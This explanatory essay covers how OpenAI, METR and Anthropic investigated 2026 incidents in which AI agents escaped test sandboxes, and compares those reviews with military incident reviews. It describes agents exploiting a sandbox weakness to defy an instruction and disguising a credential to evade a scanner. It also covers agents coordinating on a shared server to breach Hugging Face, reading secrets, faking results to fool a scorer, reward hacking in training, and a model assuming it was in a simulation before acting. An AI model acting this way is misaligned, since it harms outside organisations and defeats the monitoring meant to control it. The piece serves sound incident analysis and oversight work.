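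By the following summer, the Navy was using both types of boat for more tasks. In July 2026 US forces sent three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a port at an Iranian naval base, the first time they had used sea drones in combat, according to a Central Command statement quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026). On 17 July a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise, off Hawaii. The commander of the unit that operates it said the Navy had designed the boat for a limited set of tasks but now also used it for escort and surveillance. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) quotes her as saying, "we don’t even know where we’re going to take it yet". The boat's record on earlier tasks is weaker evidence of how it will perform on a new one, so the Navy needs new evidence for escort work even if the boat's surveillance record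 is clean.

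## How AI laboratories reviewed their agents' incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents built on their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions because the tests measure how dangerous a model could be. In each case the agents acted without authorisation, and the laboratory had left a security gap that let them do so. Closing the gap contains the next agent without changing what it will try, while retraining the agent leaves a gap that another could exploit.

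### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier incident with a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had been released for limited internal use. In a test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and was told to post the results only to Slack, a messaging service. But the public benchmark it was working on asks people to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to post the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7.

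The boundary was faulty because the sandbox had a hole and the model had received two conflicting instructions. The model was also at fault, because the word "only" resolved the conflict and the model had to get past a barrier to disobey. Earlier models had stopped at the same barrier.

In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential until the scanner no longer recognised the credential. The model told the user what it was doing. OpenAI's controls examined one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable by itself.

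OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better, after finding that its models got worse at this on long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. With the new safeguards in place, engineers then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity.

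The post gives no numbers and does not explain how OpenAI graded severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the lack of damage was partly luck.

On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had monitored its models' reasoning mainly during employees' coding work, and much less during research such as these tests.

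### What happened at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known vulnerability and has to turn that vulnerability into a working attack. The instructions allowed it to use only that vulnerability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, but the agents could fetch software packages from the same internal server.

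According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used that server as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent were running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

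OpenAI's report also shows how many chances the company had to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training leave one another notes on the shared server and reach the internet through it; an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the test |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' traffic brings the server down; responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it |
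| 6 to 7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |
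| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |

The early July repair lasted less than two days. Engineers had removed the agents' shared login and blocked the weakness the agents had used, so the same attack would have failed. But the agents still had the shared server and the same reasons to misuse it, and they found another weakness. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although their responders had come across it nine days before the rebuild. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

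The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin shutting down the test until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Some agents ran on a different internal model. They found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access, so withdrawing the first model would not have prevented this.

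Hugging Face had meanwhile done its own investigation, reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The companies connected their cases by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

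### Why the agents did it

METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the scoring software worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the code that proves a task is complete, so they hardly needed to steal the answers. But they believed that the scoring software would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the code in the wrong way. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

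The agents broke into another company to get around a check that, as METR understands it, the scorer did not make. They could have passed by handing in the code.

The evidence about the agents' motives is more mixed than either summary. METR used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The software classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions for about 30 per cent, but METR had no time to check the classifications closely. The motive matters when engineers choose a repair, because moving the answers somewhere safer would do little about an agent that is trying to find out how it is being graded.

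Both explanations begin with tasks that the agents could not do. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

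An impossible task does not excuse an agent for leaving its sandbox, and these agents generally knew they were exceeding their authority. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third stopped another agent from emailing the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that this would be social engineering. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

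OpenAI traced some of this conduct to its own training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set a particular time on a post through an interface that didn't allow this, and it earned its reward by taking control of the machine. The training was teaching the model to treat barriers as part of the problem to solve, and OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as one of its training runs went on.

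The laboratory is responsible for both faults, but they need different repairs. Correcting the agents' conduct requires changing their training and removing broken tasks. The boundary failed because supposedly separate agents shared a server and a login, and because compromising one service was enough to get them onto the internet.

### How much the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI ran the main investigation, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also let in two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days on site over three visits and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

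OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300, with the agents' reasoning included. To check what was still missing, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

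The review had other limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. The seven questions the two sides agreed on did not include whether the safeguards worked, whether OpenAI had investigated properly or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The reviewers could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

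METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, including missing a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that it had lied but is not confident that it would have noticed. A review team in a hurry will be tempted to rely on an involved model too, but it would be safer to use a model that had no part in the incident.

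At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained results that an agent had faked, mostly to see whether it could fool the scorer. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI reported that the tampering it observed never affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found the fakes in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two statements may refer to different runs or different logs, but the published reports do not make this clear.

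### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI took the broadest precautions first. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym entirely and at first cut off all outgoing network traffic from the research environment. It later removed the shared server. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every task using the family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family still running. Withdrawing a system requires a complete list of what is in service, which is harder to keep for software than for drones because software is easier to copy.

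OpenAI's longer-term plan addresses faults in both the boundary and the agents' conduct. The company requires risky code to run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network control, so that compromising one service should no longer be enough to breach the boundary. It is also adding training against unauthorised access and setting thresholds for when misbehaviour should interrupt a training run.

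OpenAI also changed who has to act on an alert. Monitoring software now examines agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing as well as coding, and OpenAI wants it to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, someone is on call at all hours, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The on-call staff on 27 June let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would have required them to justify that decision.

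OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so those methods should detect it.

The company also claims, with hindsight, that agents in early experiments became at least 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they had the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. This would be a large improvement for very little effort. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents, about seven would still have taken part. That might have been enough, because one agent found the first set of working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

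OpenAI had not finished several of the measures when it published its report in August. It was still developing a tool to halt tests across the company. It was also still deciding who may pause an activity, tell the people affected and approve a restart, which were the decisions that had gone wrong in June and July.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic started checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic released by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the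 US House of Representatives. The letter argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

The boundary was more clearly at fault here than at OpenAI, because the test was accidentally connected to the internet and the models could get online without breaking out. If a commander told a drone that it was on a firing range and then launched it over a town, reviewers would question the commander first.

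But the letter also quotes Anthropic's account of how one model, Mythos 5, reasoned about publishing a harmful software package. The model recognised that this would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This was a fault in conduct, because the model had no way to be sure and acted on the more convenient assumption, when the possibility of a real attack should have stopped it.

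In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet. The tasks were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a correctly configured environment would not have been enough to prevent unauthorised actions.

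In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this serious. It has since added tests specifically for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which an agent can pass only by giving up or asking for help. This is a good way to turn an incident into a regression test, though a model that recognises the exercise may behave better in it than elsewhere.

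Anthropic paused some of its testing, then said on 31 August that it would resume. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned to set new rules for outside companies that run its tests, hold an independent review with METR, and move 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. The company also announced real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). The rules for outside testers address the original mistake most directly, because Anthropic had relied on a boundary that another company configured.

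### Compared with military reviews

The laboratories had far better records than most military reviewers. They could read what more than a thousand agents had done and what each had written just before acting. US Central Command, by contrast, could not say whether AI had played any part in the 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq. The laboratories' records still had gaps, including the time of each action, which METR had to reconstruct because the transcripts did not give it.

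OpenAI also moved much faster than the Pentagon. It cut off the agents' network access within about a day of the alert and published its technical report 36 days after disclosing the incident, while the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab school strike more than seven months after it happened. This is partly because nobody had died in OpenAI's incident, and a laboratory can change its software centrally and run the test again. A military inquiry may also have to protect secret intelligence and the rights of people who could face prosecution. But OpenAI's speed had a drawback, because engineers rebuilt the server and resumed testing in early July before anyone understood why the agents were attacking it.

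Neither militaries nor AI laboratories are good at investigating themselves. OpenAI decided which outsiders to admit and agreed with them on what they would examine, much as a defence ministry decides what to release. A state can at least appoint investigators who do not need the commander's consent, such as the Dutch public prosecutor. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Logging would also make it easier to pool incident records. Anthropic found a three-month-old incident only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

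The people affected heard late in both cases. Hugging Face did not know who had broken in for a week after the attack, and a company that believes the intruder is a criminal may take different precautions from one that knows it is a rival's faulty test. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. The delay arose because OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing, so a promise to notify victims promptly would have made little difference without better monitoring.

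The laboratories have no real counterpart to the military's legal reviewer. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses what its models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees safety and security. It also hired outside lawyers after the incident, but a company's lawyers advise it on its own legal position. The reports do not identify anyone responsible for deciding, before the test, whether it was lawful to run these agents with so little isolation from other people's computers, or for reopening that decision when agents reached the internet in May. A weapons reviewer who had set a condition such as "no route to outside systems" could have treated the May events as a reason for a new review. At OpenAI, on-call security staff handled those events, and they were deciding whether to interrupt a test.
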